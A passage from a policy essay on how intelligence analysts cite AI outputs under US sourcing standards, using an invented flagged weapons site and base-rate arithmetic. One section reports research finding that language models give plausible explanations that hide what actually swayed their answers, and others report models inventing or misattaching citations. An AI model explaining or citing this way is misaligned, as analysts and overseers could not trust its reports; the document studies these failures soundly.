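If the vendor's classifier scored commercial images, its flag fits the definition of commercial information fairly well, even if the vendor sells the classifier only to intelligence agencies. The fit is less clear if the classifier scored government satellite images. An agency's own model for sorting intercepted phone calls seems to fall outside the standard, so only the general provisions of ICD 206 would apply. Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's OSINT executive, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that the standard was "the first of several updates" to guidance. But the Federation of American Scientists' list of publicly disclosed directives includes no second standard under ICD 206.

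The standard applies to reports that mix secret and open material as well as to purely open-source ones. According to Pangea Research, a full assessment needs citations with source descriptors, a daily media digest only has to identify where each item came from, and an internal research database needs no formal citations. But Babel Street describes the source descriptor as mandatory in every citation. Under both accounts, a full assessment of a suspected weapons site needs a descriptor.

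### The case for citing it

An analyst does not have to understand how a source works to cite it. Nobody can inspect an informant's memory, but analysts still tell readers what he was in a position to know, how accurate his earlier reports were and what might have led him to lie. Someone who favours citing models can therefore accept that they are opaque and argue that source descriptors exist to address this kind of doubt.

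Leaving the model out is worse than citing it. If the analyst writes that "imagery indicates" a weapons site, readers will assume that a trained person saw evidence of one in the photograph, when nobody did. A citation at least prevents that mistake, even if nobody can explain the model's score.

Citing the settings is also useful, because the same model can give quite different results if the threshold or prompt changes. If the vendor had set its threshold at 0.95 instead of 0.8, the building's score of 0.91 would have produced no flag and probably no report. A reader who sees both the score and the threshold can tell that the alarming label depends on where the vendor set the threshold, perhaps for commercial reasons.

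Citations become more useful as more analysts follow the same format. With a thousand endnotes about classifiers, reviewers could count how many judgments depend on one vendor's product, and in which agencies. Regular citation may also put some pressure on vendors. Eliot Jardines, who used to lead open-source work at ODNI, told Federal News Network that industry can use the standard because it is unclassified. Vendors can therefore find out which facts their customers have to report. An agency whose analysts keep writing "not disclosed" has a good reason to demand the missing facts in the next contract.

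### What the endnote should contain

Zubic reports that the standard has separate rules for machine learning, computer vision and generative AI, but he gives one checklist for all three. It consists of the tool's name, performance metrics such as precision and recall, the origin of the training data, and the model version with any relevant parameters. Pangea Research is more specific about computer vision and generative AI. Together the accounts yield these fields:

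| | Machine learning | Computer vision | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Tool name, model version | Tool name, model version | Tool or platform name, model version |
| Settings | Relevant parameters | Confidence threshold that the analyst applied | Prompt, any system-level instructions |
| Training | Origin of the training data | Origin and content of the training data | Origin of the training data |
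| Performance | Metrics such as precision and recall | Accuracy rate, precision and recall | Metrics such as precision and recall |

The entries for machine learning are from Zubic's general checklist, as are the training and performance entries for generative AI. ODNI's text may divide them more finely.

Precision is the share of a model's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the model finds. Both measures suit a classifier, which either flags a building or does not. They are harder to apply to a chatbot's summary, which may be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth. An analyst could therefore have trouble filling in the performance field even if the developer cooperates fully.

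Cook (2024), in *How New National Intelligence Standards Can Professionalize OSINT for the Whole Community*, writes that analysts must cite AI use in collection, analysis and reporting. Analysts would therefore need to mention a tool that only selected or translated some articles, even if the articles themselves are the sources. Pangea Research explains that when a provider did not create the data it supplies, the citation should give the owner or creator, the place where the data is hosted, and any enrichments or changes. In the example of the flagged building, the vendor's composite was a change to images that probably belonged to satellite companies.

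### The Beijing prompt

Babel Street reproduces two example source descriptors from the standard. The first describes an invented website, PlatformXYZ, which is hosted by a think tank. The site's mission is to increase public spending on some subject, and guest authors publish original, factual research there, though often from the think tank's policy position. The second, for generative AI, states that the analyst used a platform called TalkXYZ and repeats the prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing and its history, with citations from National Geographic.

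A sceptical reader learns from the PlatformXYZ descriptor that the facts are probably sound but that the authors may have left out arguments for spending less. The TalkXYZ descriptor has nothing comparable. As Babel Street quotes the standard, a descriptor should cover "factors that affect or indicate the quality or credibility of a single source". A prompt affects the quality of an answer but does not indicate how good the answer is. The reader learns that somebody asked for citations from National Geographic, but not whether the platform supplied real ones, whether anyone looked them up, or how often TalkXYZ gets Chinese history wrong.

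The prompt is still worth having, because a reader who has only the answer can't tell whether the question was leading. If an analyst asks a chatbot which features of a building suggest a weapons plant, the chatbot will probably list some. If the analyst instead asks what the building might be, the chatbot may suggest a vaccine plant first.

The rest of the endnote may give the model version and date, so it would be unfair to judge the standard by this example alone. The version and date would identify the output more exactly, but they would help the reader decide how far to trust it only if someone had tested that version on similar questions and published the results.

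### A descriptor for the flagged building

Using the fields for computer vision, the analyst could write the following, with an invented version number and date:

> The source is version 4.2 of a commercial image classifier (maker and product named), run on 3 March. Its input was a composite of exterior satellite images from the preceding six weeks. The composite was not retained. The classifier gave a score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the maker's software labels scores above 0.8 "suspected biological weapons site". The maker claims 95 per cent accuracy, but the test is not described and the agency has not verified the figure. The classifier's precision, recall, training data origin and known failure modes are NOT DISCLOSED. The owners of the earlier images in the composite are UNKNOWN.

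This descriptor is better than the Beijing example and longer than most endnotes. However, nearly everything the analyst could fill in either identifies the output or explains how the label came about. The performance and training fields, which would help a reader decide how far to rely on the flag, are blank. The vendor's 95 per cent figure does not fill the performance fields because it measures overall accuracy, not precision or recall. If a vendor disclosed nothing, the descriptor would also lack that figure and the threshold, leaving only a product name, a version, a date and a score.

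Even so, the blanks are informative. A policymaker who reads "NOT DISCLOSED" four times in one note may well ask why the agency bought the product. But if every AI endnote contains the same blanks, readers may come to regard them as part of the format.

### Who could fill in the blanks

Some developers publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, training data and test results. Model cards could supply several of the missing fields, but developers decide for themselves what to include. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score the makers of large general-purpose models on what they disclose, has repeatedly found that training data is among the areas where they disclose least. Small firms that sell image classifiers to governments operate in a different market, and they may tell a customer under contract what they would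 not publish.

Congress has tried to make sure that agencies ask for documentation when they get AI from third parties. A law reproduced with its amendments in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* gave the Director of National Intelligence until December 2024 to set minimum requirements for that documentation. It also called for guidelines on how to write performance objectives for these products and enforce them by contract. ODNI's ICD 505 followed in January 2025, but it leaves most of the detail to later guidance.

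In December 2025 Congress went further and required the intelligence community's chief information officer to give agencies template contract terms that address data rights and reduce dependence on proprietary information. Each agency head must track and evaluate the performance of the agency's AI, whether bought or built in-house. The community's chief AI officer, or another official the Director chooses, must set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common uses such as object detection and recognition. If agencies carry out these requirements, analysts could eventually replace "NOT DISCLOSED" in an endnote with a test result. But the law does not require that these results reach the analysts who write endnotes, or their readers.

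The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, has launched a pilot, known as AGAIM, that aims to set a government standard for judging how robust and reliable computer vision models are (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). Accreditation would help most when a vendor keeps its model's details secret, because an official body could examine them without publishing them. Analysts could then state in the descriptor that the body had accredited version 4.2, and for what task. This would resemble asset validation, in which analysts rely on checks carried out by others. But readers would still need to know whether the examiners had tested the model on anything like a biological weapons plant.

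### What ICD 505 adds

ICS 206-01 governs what analysts write about AI outputs, but whether they have anything to write depends partly on ICD 505, which governs the AI itself.

Its most direct provision on sourcing requires that people who receive data within the intelligence community be told, for example through a watermark, if AI "produced or substantially influenced" it. The rule covers data as well as finished reports, so a flag should still be recognisable as a machine's work after it has passed through another agency. ODNI allows exceptions where operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent notice. It does not explain what counts as substantial influence. If software ranked ten thousand buildings and a person then examined the top fifty, the software strongly influenced which sites the person saw, but perhaps not what the person wrote about each one.

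A watermark is even less informative than the Beijing descriptor, since it need not name the model. Agencies across the community must be able to search the registry of AI models electronically, so an analyst who knew the model's name and version could look up its other details there. If an entry includes test results and the origin of the training data, one search could fill most of the blanks in the draft descriptor. Agencies may keep separate registries for models that are too sensitive for general discovery, and these may well include some models used against weapons programmes.

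ICD 505 requires traceability only as far as practicable, so the agency in the example might argue that it could not store every composite. It would be hard to accept that it could not store the few composites that led to flags, and harder still that it could not keep a list of the images in them. ODNI also requires that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" what AI recommends or finds. An analyst can easily reject a score of 0.91, but challenging it is much harder without the images or the features behind it.

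A classification rule may also limit who can open the source that an endnote cites. If a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its outputs by default take the highest classification and tightest restrictions of all that data. A summary of newspaper articles could then be top secret because of other data the model had processed. Staff may apply a lower marking if classification guidance supports it.

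Almost none of this applies to free tools that agencies use on the same terms as the public. When an analyst queries a free chatbot, ICD 505 does not require a watermark, a registry entry or a record linking the answer to its inputs. ICS 206-01 presumably still applies, since the answer is publicly available information, so the endnote may be the only trace of the exchange. Citation therefore matters most for free chatbots, yet the reported example for such tools is the weakest part of the standard.

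Congress narrowed this gap in December 2025 by requiring the Director to ensure that the community's AI policies apply, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments. But an agency that runs a model on its own classified network seldom uses it on the same terms as the public, so ICD 505 probably covered many of these cases already. Using a model's free public website on an unclassified computer remains exempt.

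### Whether the directive still stands

Avril Haines signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. ODNI has since made what it called a technical amendment to reflect executive orders that repealed diversity policies. In July 2026, both the Federation of American Scientists' list and ODNI's archived list still included ICD 505 and ICS 206-01.

However, ICD 505 relies on National Security Memorandum 25 for its minimum risk-management practices and its restrictions on the use of AI. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reported that President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security rescinded and replaced that memorandum and its associated guidance. The risk-management practices were the only safeguard that covered free public tools, and their status is now uncertain. The provisions on notice, traceability, the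 registry and analytic standards do not depend on the old memorandum, and there is no obvious reason why they should have lapsed.

More changes are likely. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was preparing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption. Faster adoption can conflict with documentation, and the framework could strengthen or drop the sourcing provisions.

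### Withdrawing the outputs of a defective model

If version 4.2 did turn out to mistake cold stores for weapons plants, the fault might not become widely known. ODNI requires each agency to have a process for responding to inaccurate AI outputs and to tell users how to report problems. An agency must also notify the chief AI officer of changes to its AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, at least 30 days ahead if it expects them. But discovering that a model has been wrong all along does not clearly count as a change to it. A separate provision has the chief AI officer set up procedures for sharing information when a contractor's system shows risks to safety, security or trustworthiness. Systematic mislabelling ought to qualify, but that will depend on how the officer writes the procedures.

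Once the agencies know about the fault, staff can search the endnotes for version 4.2. Later reports are harder to find if they cite the first report instead of the flag, which wouldn't happen if everyone followed the rule on citing original sources. Congress has asked for guidelines on tracking "dependencies in adjacent systems, capabilities, or processes" when an agency retrains or retires a model, but a finished assessment probably isn't any of these. For warning readers, ODNI lists a policy memorandum on standards and procedures for revised or recalled intelligence products.

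The record of a source may also be gone by the time the source is found to be defective. The agencies withdrew Curveball's reports 19 months after the October 2002 estimate, but the duty to keep a record of a changeable source may end after a year. The trade outlet MeriTalk notes that agencies often keep their own products permanently, while retention periods for outside material may differ. A report with a perfect endnote might therefore outlast the record of the flag it cites. The agency could then tell readers that the source was defective, but it could not check whether this particular building was a cold store.

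The developer of a free chatbot does not know that an intelligence analyst relied on an answer, so it cannot notify the analyst of a fault in the model. It may also change the model without announcing what was wrong with the old one. The analyst's agency would have to notice the fault itself, and would have no registry entry showing who else had used the tool.

Endnotes are least useful when a defective model has missed something. A plant that the classifier scored at 0.3 produces no flag and normally no citation, so searching endnotes for version 4.2 would find nothing to correct. Yet a report may depend on such scores. For example, a judgment that the country has only one suspected site depends on every building the classifier scored below the threshold. Under ICD 206, the analyst should cite the whole run for that judgment, including the thousands of images in which the software found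 nothing, but it would be easy to cite only the flag.

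## Tracing the output to the material beneath it

Suppose an analyst asks a search tool what the agency holds on a building, and the tool returns a summary of three embassy cables. The analyst can read the cables and cite them instead of the tool. On this view, a model is a method, like a database query or a statistical formula, and the sources are the reports, images and records that went into it. The endnotes cite those sources, and the report describes the model separately as methodology.

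### The case for calling the model a method

The rule that analysts cite the most original usable source supports tracing an AI output to the material beneath it. It prevents the familiar mistake of counting one source as several. If three agencies run different language models over the same embassy cable and analysts cite the models instead of the cable, a reader sees three sources that agree when there is only one. Tracing also makes it easier to find the affected assessments if the embassy withdraws the cable.

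ICD 203 also supports treating the classifier as a method, because it separates information from judgments. An analyst who cites the classifier as the source of a "suspected biological weapons site" presents a conclusion as if somebody had collected it, whereas one who treats it as a method has to defend the conclusion. ODNI also wants reports to state any assumption that is the "linchpin" of an argument and to explain what follows if it is wrong. A report that relies on the flag assumes that this model can distinguish a weapons plant from a vaccine plant by its exterior. If the model is a method, that assumption belongs in the main text, where a policymaker is more likely to read it than in an endnote. This is probably the best reason to prefer the method view.

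*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues instead that where nobody can fully explain an AI system, agencies may need to treat it "as a source itself" and assess it much as they assess human sources. A model may find patterns that people cannot verify by other means, and an agency that refuses to use it may miss a threat. ICD 206's definition of a source is broad enough to allow this treatment. ICS 206-01 already requires analysts to cite AI outputs based on public or commercial material, so for those outputs the method view can only add a citation to the underlying document.

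Much of the dispute over whether to call a model a source or a method depends on whether the underlying material supports the judgment without the model. If a model summarizes cables and the cables support the summary, the report can cite the cables and need not credit the model as a source. But if the model's output is the only basis for saying that a photograph shows weapons, calling the model a method leaves the judgment without a source.

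### What McMahon asks of the tool and the analyst

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what a generative AI tool would have to do for an analyst to use it and still comply with ICD 203. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote the paper on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. He focused on two of the nine tradecraft standards, the separation of information from judgment and the analysis of alternatives.

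In his account, the tool must cite source documents so the analyst can open them and recreate the finding. It must mark exact wording, for example with quotation marks, and be able to report facts without characterising them. His example is a surveillance team's report on an espionage suspect who drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" has replaced the observations with a conclusion. If it suggests that the driving was counter-surveillance, it should cite a document that defines such behaviour, so the analyst can decide whether the definition fits. The classifier's flag comes with no list of observed features, so by this test it is all characterisation.

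McMahon thinks the word "methodologies" in ICD 203 could cover a note on AI's role in a report, like the notes now common in academic work. But he points out that analysts may not know when AI helped produce their material, because agencies already use it so widely to sort and search data.

His main concern is who owns the analysis. He cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own, and he proposes new wording for the section of ICD 203 on objectivity. Under this wording, analysts who use generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. It would apply to analysts' assessments, not to all the data that software had processed beforehand.

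Seven months later, ICD 505 made staff accountable for analysis they derive from AI, but did not adopt the requirement that they be able to explain it. An analyst can accept responsibility for a judgment based on the flagged building's score of 0.91, but can explain it only by repeating the score. Under McMahon's wording, the flag alone could not support the judgment.

McMahon did not report a test of any tool. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, which flies reconnaissance aircraft, propose research on how to measure directly whether a language model meets ICD 203's requirements for objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. The proposal gives no results. The staff note that identical inputs can produce different outputs, that models may invent sources, and that nobody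 would trust a human analyst who behaved this way. Traceability should be the easiest of the three requirements to measure, because a tester can open the cited document and compare it with the claim. Researchers outside government have done this for commercial and open-source tools.

### How a citation gets attached to a claim

Most tools that answer questions from documents use retrieval-augmented generation. A typical system works as follows:

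1. Software splits the documents into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The split may separate a claim from the sentence that qualifies it.
2. The software converts the user's question in the same way and fetches the passages with the most similar numbers. It may miss an important passage that uses different vocabulary.
3. It gives each passage a reference number and adds the passages to the model's prompt, along with the question.
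4. The model generates the answer a word or part of a word at a time, including the reference numbers. It may add something from its training data, merge two passages, drop a "possibly" or attach the wrong number.
5. The software turns the reference numbers into links.

The link between claim and passage usually breaks at the fourth step. The model generates the reference number as text, like the rest of the answer, and the basic design doesn't guarantee that the claim came from the cited passage.

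Some systems write the answer first and look for supporting documents afterwards. A citation then shows that a document agrees with the claim, but the claim did not come from that document. This matters in an intelligence report because the analyst must say what a judgment was based on, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true.

Deep research tools, which search many web pages and write long reports, have more places where a claim can be separated from its source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares them to a game of telephone. One component summarises web pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. At each stage, a component can produce a claim that its inputs do not support, rely on an input that had no citation, drop a citation, or keep only some of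 the citations a claim needs. One system in the study sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the source documents. An analyst who copied such a citation would unknowingly break the rule on original sources.

### How often the cited passage supports the claim

Published figures vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an auditing method for research tools, measures citation accuracy and thoroughness separately. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations support the statements they are attached to, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The sources could have supported the answer's statements in ten places, so thoroughness is 4/10. An answer with one good citation could have perfect accuracy and leave every other statement unsupported.

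Some of the highest figures for citation accuracy come from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy on these tasks ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. It also reports that the best system scored only 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a newer set of 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity's search product.

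*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures. The researchers had 14 models write cited reports and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. An analyst who only opened the link and skimmed the page would often wrongly conclude that the source supported the claim.

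More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They tested only these two models, but the result is a reason not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of care.

These figures may be too low. A language model graded the claims and failed any whose support was uncertain. The researchers calibrated the grading by reviewing 50 to 100 of the model's decisions. If several sentences came before a single citation, the researchers applied the citation to all of them, although it may have belonged only to the last. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes, because the reported success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which fits 30 questions per model but not 130. Differences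 in grading probably explain much of the gap between these results and the previous year's 78 to 94%.

Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall, which is, among claims that needed a citation, the share with adequate support. This is a harder test because uncited claims count as failures. On 20 tasks, three leading open-source systems scored 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. The lowest-scoring system, which ran on a much smaller model, often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that did not contain it. Yet its reports scored about as well for overall quality as those of the system with 28.5%, so a reader could not have spotted the problem from the quality of the report.

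The researchers also found that components working on one document at a time made far fewer mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three systems, 3.8% of the extracts from single documents had lost necessary context, while 70.8% of sampled sentences in notes that combined several documents contained an error. When the researchers gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 tasks. The standard errors were about four points, so some of that gain may be chance. The automated grader agreed with human judges on 76% of the 50 sentences they compared, but grading errors can't easily explain such a large difference in error rates between the extracts and the notes. That difference supports McMahon's demand for exact quotations.

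None of these experiments used classified archives or intelligence questions, but they suggest that an analyst should not copy a tool's citation into an endnote without opening the document. Once the analyst has read the passage and found that it supports the claim, the tool's error rate no longer matters for that claim, and the analyst can cite the document as usual.

However, checking citations will not reveal what the search missed. Suppose the tool finds eight reports that describe the building as a weapons plant, but misses a customs record of vaccine equipment because the record uses a trade name. All eight citations could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. The description of the method should therefore say which collections the tool searched, what the analyst asked for and how many documents the analyst read.

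### Outputs with no document to cite

A chatbot that answers without searching relies on what it learned in training, and its weights do not record which document contributed to which answer. If the analyst asks for a reference, the chatbot will generate one, which may be correct, irrelevant or made up.

The analyst can look for a real document that says the same thing as the chatbot. A good one can support the judgment, but the analyst should not present it as the origin of the chatbot's answer. If there is none, the analyst can cite only the chatbot.

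With the image classifier, the analyst can cite the photograph but still cannot show the reason for its label. In ICD 206, ODNI expects a source's relevance to be clear to a reader who looks it up, and requires the report to explain the relevance if it is not. A reader who opens the photograph of the flagged building may well wonder why it is in a report on biological weapons. The only explanation is that the classifier gave it a score of 0.91, so an analyst who cites the image instead of the model still has to mention the model to explain why the image is evidence.

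Better traceability under ICD 505 would have preserved the deleted composite, but not the reason for the score.

### Asking the model to explain itself

The analyst could ask the model for its reasons. McMahon wants agencies to use tools that meet the National Institute of Standards and Technology's principles for explainable AI, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. SCSP distinguishes explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a particular result. The analyst with the flagged building needs the second kind.

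Language models readily supply an explanation for their answers, and many now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether this text reflects what drove the answer by adding something to the question that sways the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biasing influences to the prompts they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment they arranged the example questions so that the right answer was always "A". In another they had the user suggest an answer. These influences reduced the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The researchers then read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the influence. The rest gave plausible arguments for the model's answer.

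Reasoning models did better, but still not well. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined cases where a hint added to a multiple-choice question had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so, as with Curveball, the detail in an account was not evidence of its honesty.

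Other results from 2025 are more encouraging. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, it nearly always wrote those steps down. Written reasoning may therefore be a fairly good guide when a task is too hard to do without it. A model asked whether a building looks suspicious could probably answer without writing anything down, so its explanation deserves less trust.

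In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and checked whether models consistently gave the same answer to both and justified each one. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This is real progress, but the test detects only explanations that contradict each other, so a model that always favoured the same wrong answer for a reason it never stated would pass.

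All these models are now at least a year old, and their successors may explain their answers better. An agency could test this by planting hints in its own questions, such as a remark that a senior official already believes the building is a weapons plant. Until it has tested the model its analysts use, the analysts have no good grounds for presenting the model's explanation as the cause of its answer.

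### Heat maps

An image classifier usually gives no written reasons for its score, but its developer may supply a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most. On the flagged building, the map might highlight a ventilation stack. Because the map looks like an explanation, an analyst could easily paste it into a report.

Some heat maps have little to do with what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, which destroyed their ability to recognise anything. Several methods still produced much the same maps. They were mainly picking out edges in the image. Other methods passed the test, so an analyst needs to know which method the developer used.

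Even a sound map shows only which parts of the image affected the model's output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (Rudin, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a husky, where the map for the correct label, "Siberian husky", looks almost identical to the map for "transverse flute". Similarly, a highlighted stack is equally consistent with a model that has learned to recognise the exhaust filters of a high-containment laboratory and with one that gives high scores to any industrial roof.

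Heat maps are also poor at exposing faults that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on irrelevant cues. The explanations they tested, including heat maps, were ineffective at revealing this reliance when users did not know which cue to look for. Some maps also pointed to a cue that the model did not use. If the classifier confuses cold stores with weapons plants, an analyst who does not already suspect this will probably not learn it from a heat map.

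Painting out the stack and rerunning the classifier would be a more direct check, although the edit itself might cause the classifier to err. The agency cannot do this here because it no longer has the original input.

### What an analyst may cite an explanation for

An analyst may cite an explanation as a record of what the model produced. It can also suggest where to look. If an imagery analyst examines the photograph and finds the stack, the report can cite the photograph and that person's reading of it. The explanation should not count as a second piece of evidence alongside the score, because both came from the same model. Nor should the report give it as the reason for the score unless somebody has tested the connection. For the flagged building, the analyst could add this to the endnote:

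> The maker's heat map highlights a ventilation stack. An imagery analyst confirmed that the stack appears in the latest image. The agency has not tested whether the stack affected the score. Vaccine plants and food laboratories may have similar stacks.

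## Grading the model by its tested record

An agency with a copy of the classifier and enough known sites can count how often its flags are right, even if nobody can explain why the classifier gave the building a score of 0.91. Supporters of this approach would put the results in the source descriptor and treat any explanation of the score as a bonus.

### The case for relying on a good record

People depend on many instruments they can't inspect. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and that we still hold doctors responsible for how they use them.

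Drugs are a better example, because even experts couldn't explain how some of them worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin because it worked, for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Trusting plausible explanations, meanwhile, has harmed patients. Surgeons treated breast cancer with very extensive operations because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would leave less to recur, and it took clinical trials to show that the theory was wrong.

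The same could happen with the flagged building. A count of how often the classifier is right about such buildings would be better evidence than a good story about a ventilation stack that might serve a high-containment laboratory.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends this position on philosophical grounds. It calls a process opaque to a person who can't access and check all the steps that justify its result. Most computer simulations are opaque to everyone in this sense, since no human has the time or memory to follow them. If justified belief required checking each step, scientists could not justifiably believe the results of their own simulations.

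Durán and Formanek's solution adapts process reliabilism, a theory from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup from the same machine will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, holds that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. Durán has since extended the idea to a broader range of algorithms.

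In Goldman's theory, the believer does not need to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter. Anyone who calls a simulation reliable because it passed some check must have reasons to trust the check. An analyst therefore can't just repeat the brochure's unexplained 95 per cent. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification and validation, which establish that the program computes what its designers intended and that its results match measurements of the real world;
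- robustness analysis, which examines whether differently built models give the same result;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use;
- expert knowledge, which they consider fairly weak on its own.

Confidence in an image classifier has to come mostly from validation. Its learned weights are not based on a theory of weapons plants, so experts have little to endorse except the results.

Durán and Jongsma apply the argument to medical AI and use it against people who demand explanations. Rudin would exclude black boxes from medicine. Durán and Jongsma reply that a program which explains another program is itself opaque, so a doctor who trusts the explanation is still relying on an opaque program. They accept that explanations can add to the evidence that a system is reliable, but deny that explanations can replace that evidence.

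### Reliable where?

The defence applies only where conditions resemble those in which the model was tested. Durán and Formanek write that a process that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable "in a similar situation". Durán and Jongsma acknowledge this limit in medicine, where the reliability of IBM's Watson for Oncology differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Likewise, the flagged building may be in a country that the vendor's tests did not cover.

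Checking a model's record is also harder in weapons intelligence than in medicine, because a hospital usually finds out eventually whether a patient had the disease, while an agency may never find out what went on in the building. Without that feedback, the agency can't notice when a once reliable model becomes unreliable.

Believing a result is also different from deciding to act on it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that warns of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups could trust the algorithm completely. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also discuss this difference in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and they still see reasons for fear. In intelligence, a flag with a 15% chance of being right might justify ordering another photograph,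 but bombing the building on that basis would be reckless. The source descriptor can give the policymaker that probability but can't determine what to do.

### What "95 per cent" can mean

Suppose the agency tests version 4.2 of the classifier and finds that it flags 90% of real biological weapons sites (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of innocent buildings. If the test set has 100 weapons sites and 100 innocent buildings, the classifier makes 90 correct flags and 5 false ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90 out of 95, or about 95%.

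Now the agency runs the classifier on a country with 10 real sites and 1,000 innocent buildings. With the same error rates, it makes 9 correct flags and 50 false ones, so its precision is 9 out of 59, or 15%. Precision is lower because the base rate, the share of examined buildings that are really weapons sites, fell from one in two in the test to about one in a hundred in the country.

| | Even test set | Country | Country, false flags doubled |
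|---|---|---|---|
| Real sites | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Innocent buildings | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| False flags | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% | 8% |

None of this would show in the brochure's accuracy figure. In the country, the classifier labels 959 of the 1,010 buildings correctly (9 real sites and 950 innocent buildings), an accuracy of 95%. The vendor's claim could therefore be true even though 85% of the product's flags are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would have an even higher accuracy, 99%.

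The flag is still useful evidence. A real site is 18 times as likely as an innocent building to get a flag (0.9 divided by 0.05), so a flag multiplies the odds that a building is a real site by 18. The invented figures for Curveball's technical detail gave a multiplier of only 1.5. But the odds started at 1 to 100, so the flag raises them only to 18 to 100, a 15% chance.

If the analyst already had other evidence that gave this building a one in five chance of being a weapons site, the flag would raise the odds from 1:4 to 18:4, a chance of 82%. (This assumes that whatever prompted the other evidence did not also raise the score.) The same flag can therefore mean that a building is probably a weapons site or probably not, depending on how likely that was before the flag. A precision figure means little unless the descriptor also gives the base rate behind it.

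Nobody knows the base rate for secret weapons sites. If the country had one real site instead of ten, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. If it had none, every flag would be false, however good the classifier. Judging by what the Iraq Survey Group found, every flag from a classifier run on Iraq in 2002 would have been false. The analyst can still report what the precision would be for several plausible numbers of sites.

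The 5% is also an average, and may not apply to the building in question. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 innocent buildings are places such as vaccine plants and food laboratories, and that the classifier wrongly flags 41 of them but only 9 of the 900 houses, schools and warehouses. The overall rate is still 5%, and testers can make almost any classifier look good by filling the test set with houses. But for a building on an industrial estate with a loading bay and ventilation equipment, the relevant figure is 41%, and a flag then multiplies the odds by only about 2.

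### Nine hits on ten known sites

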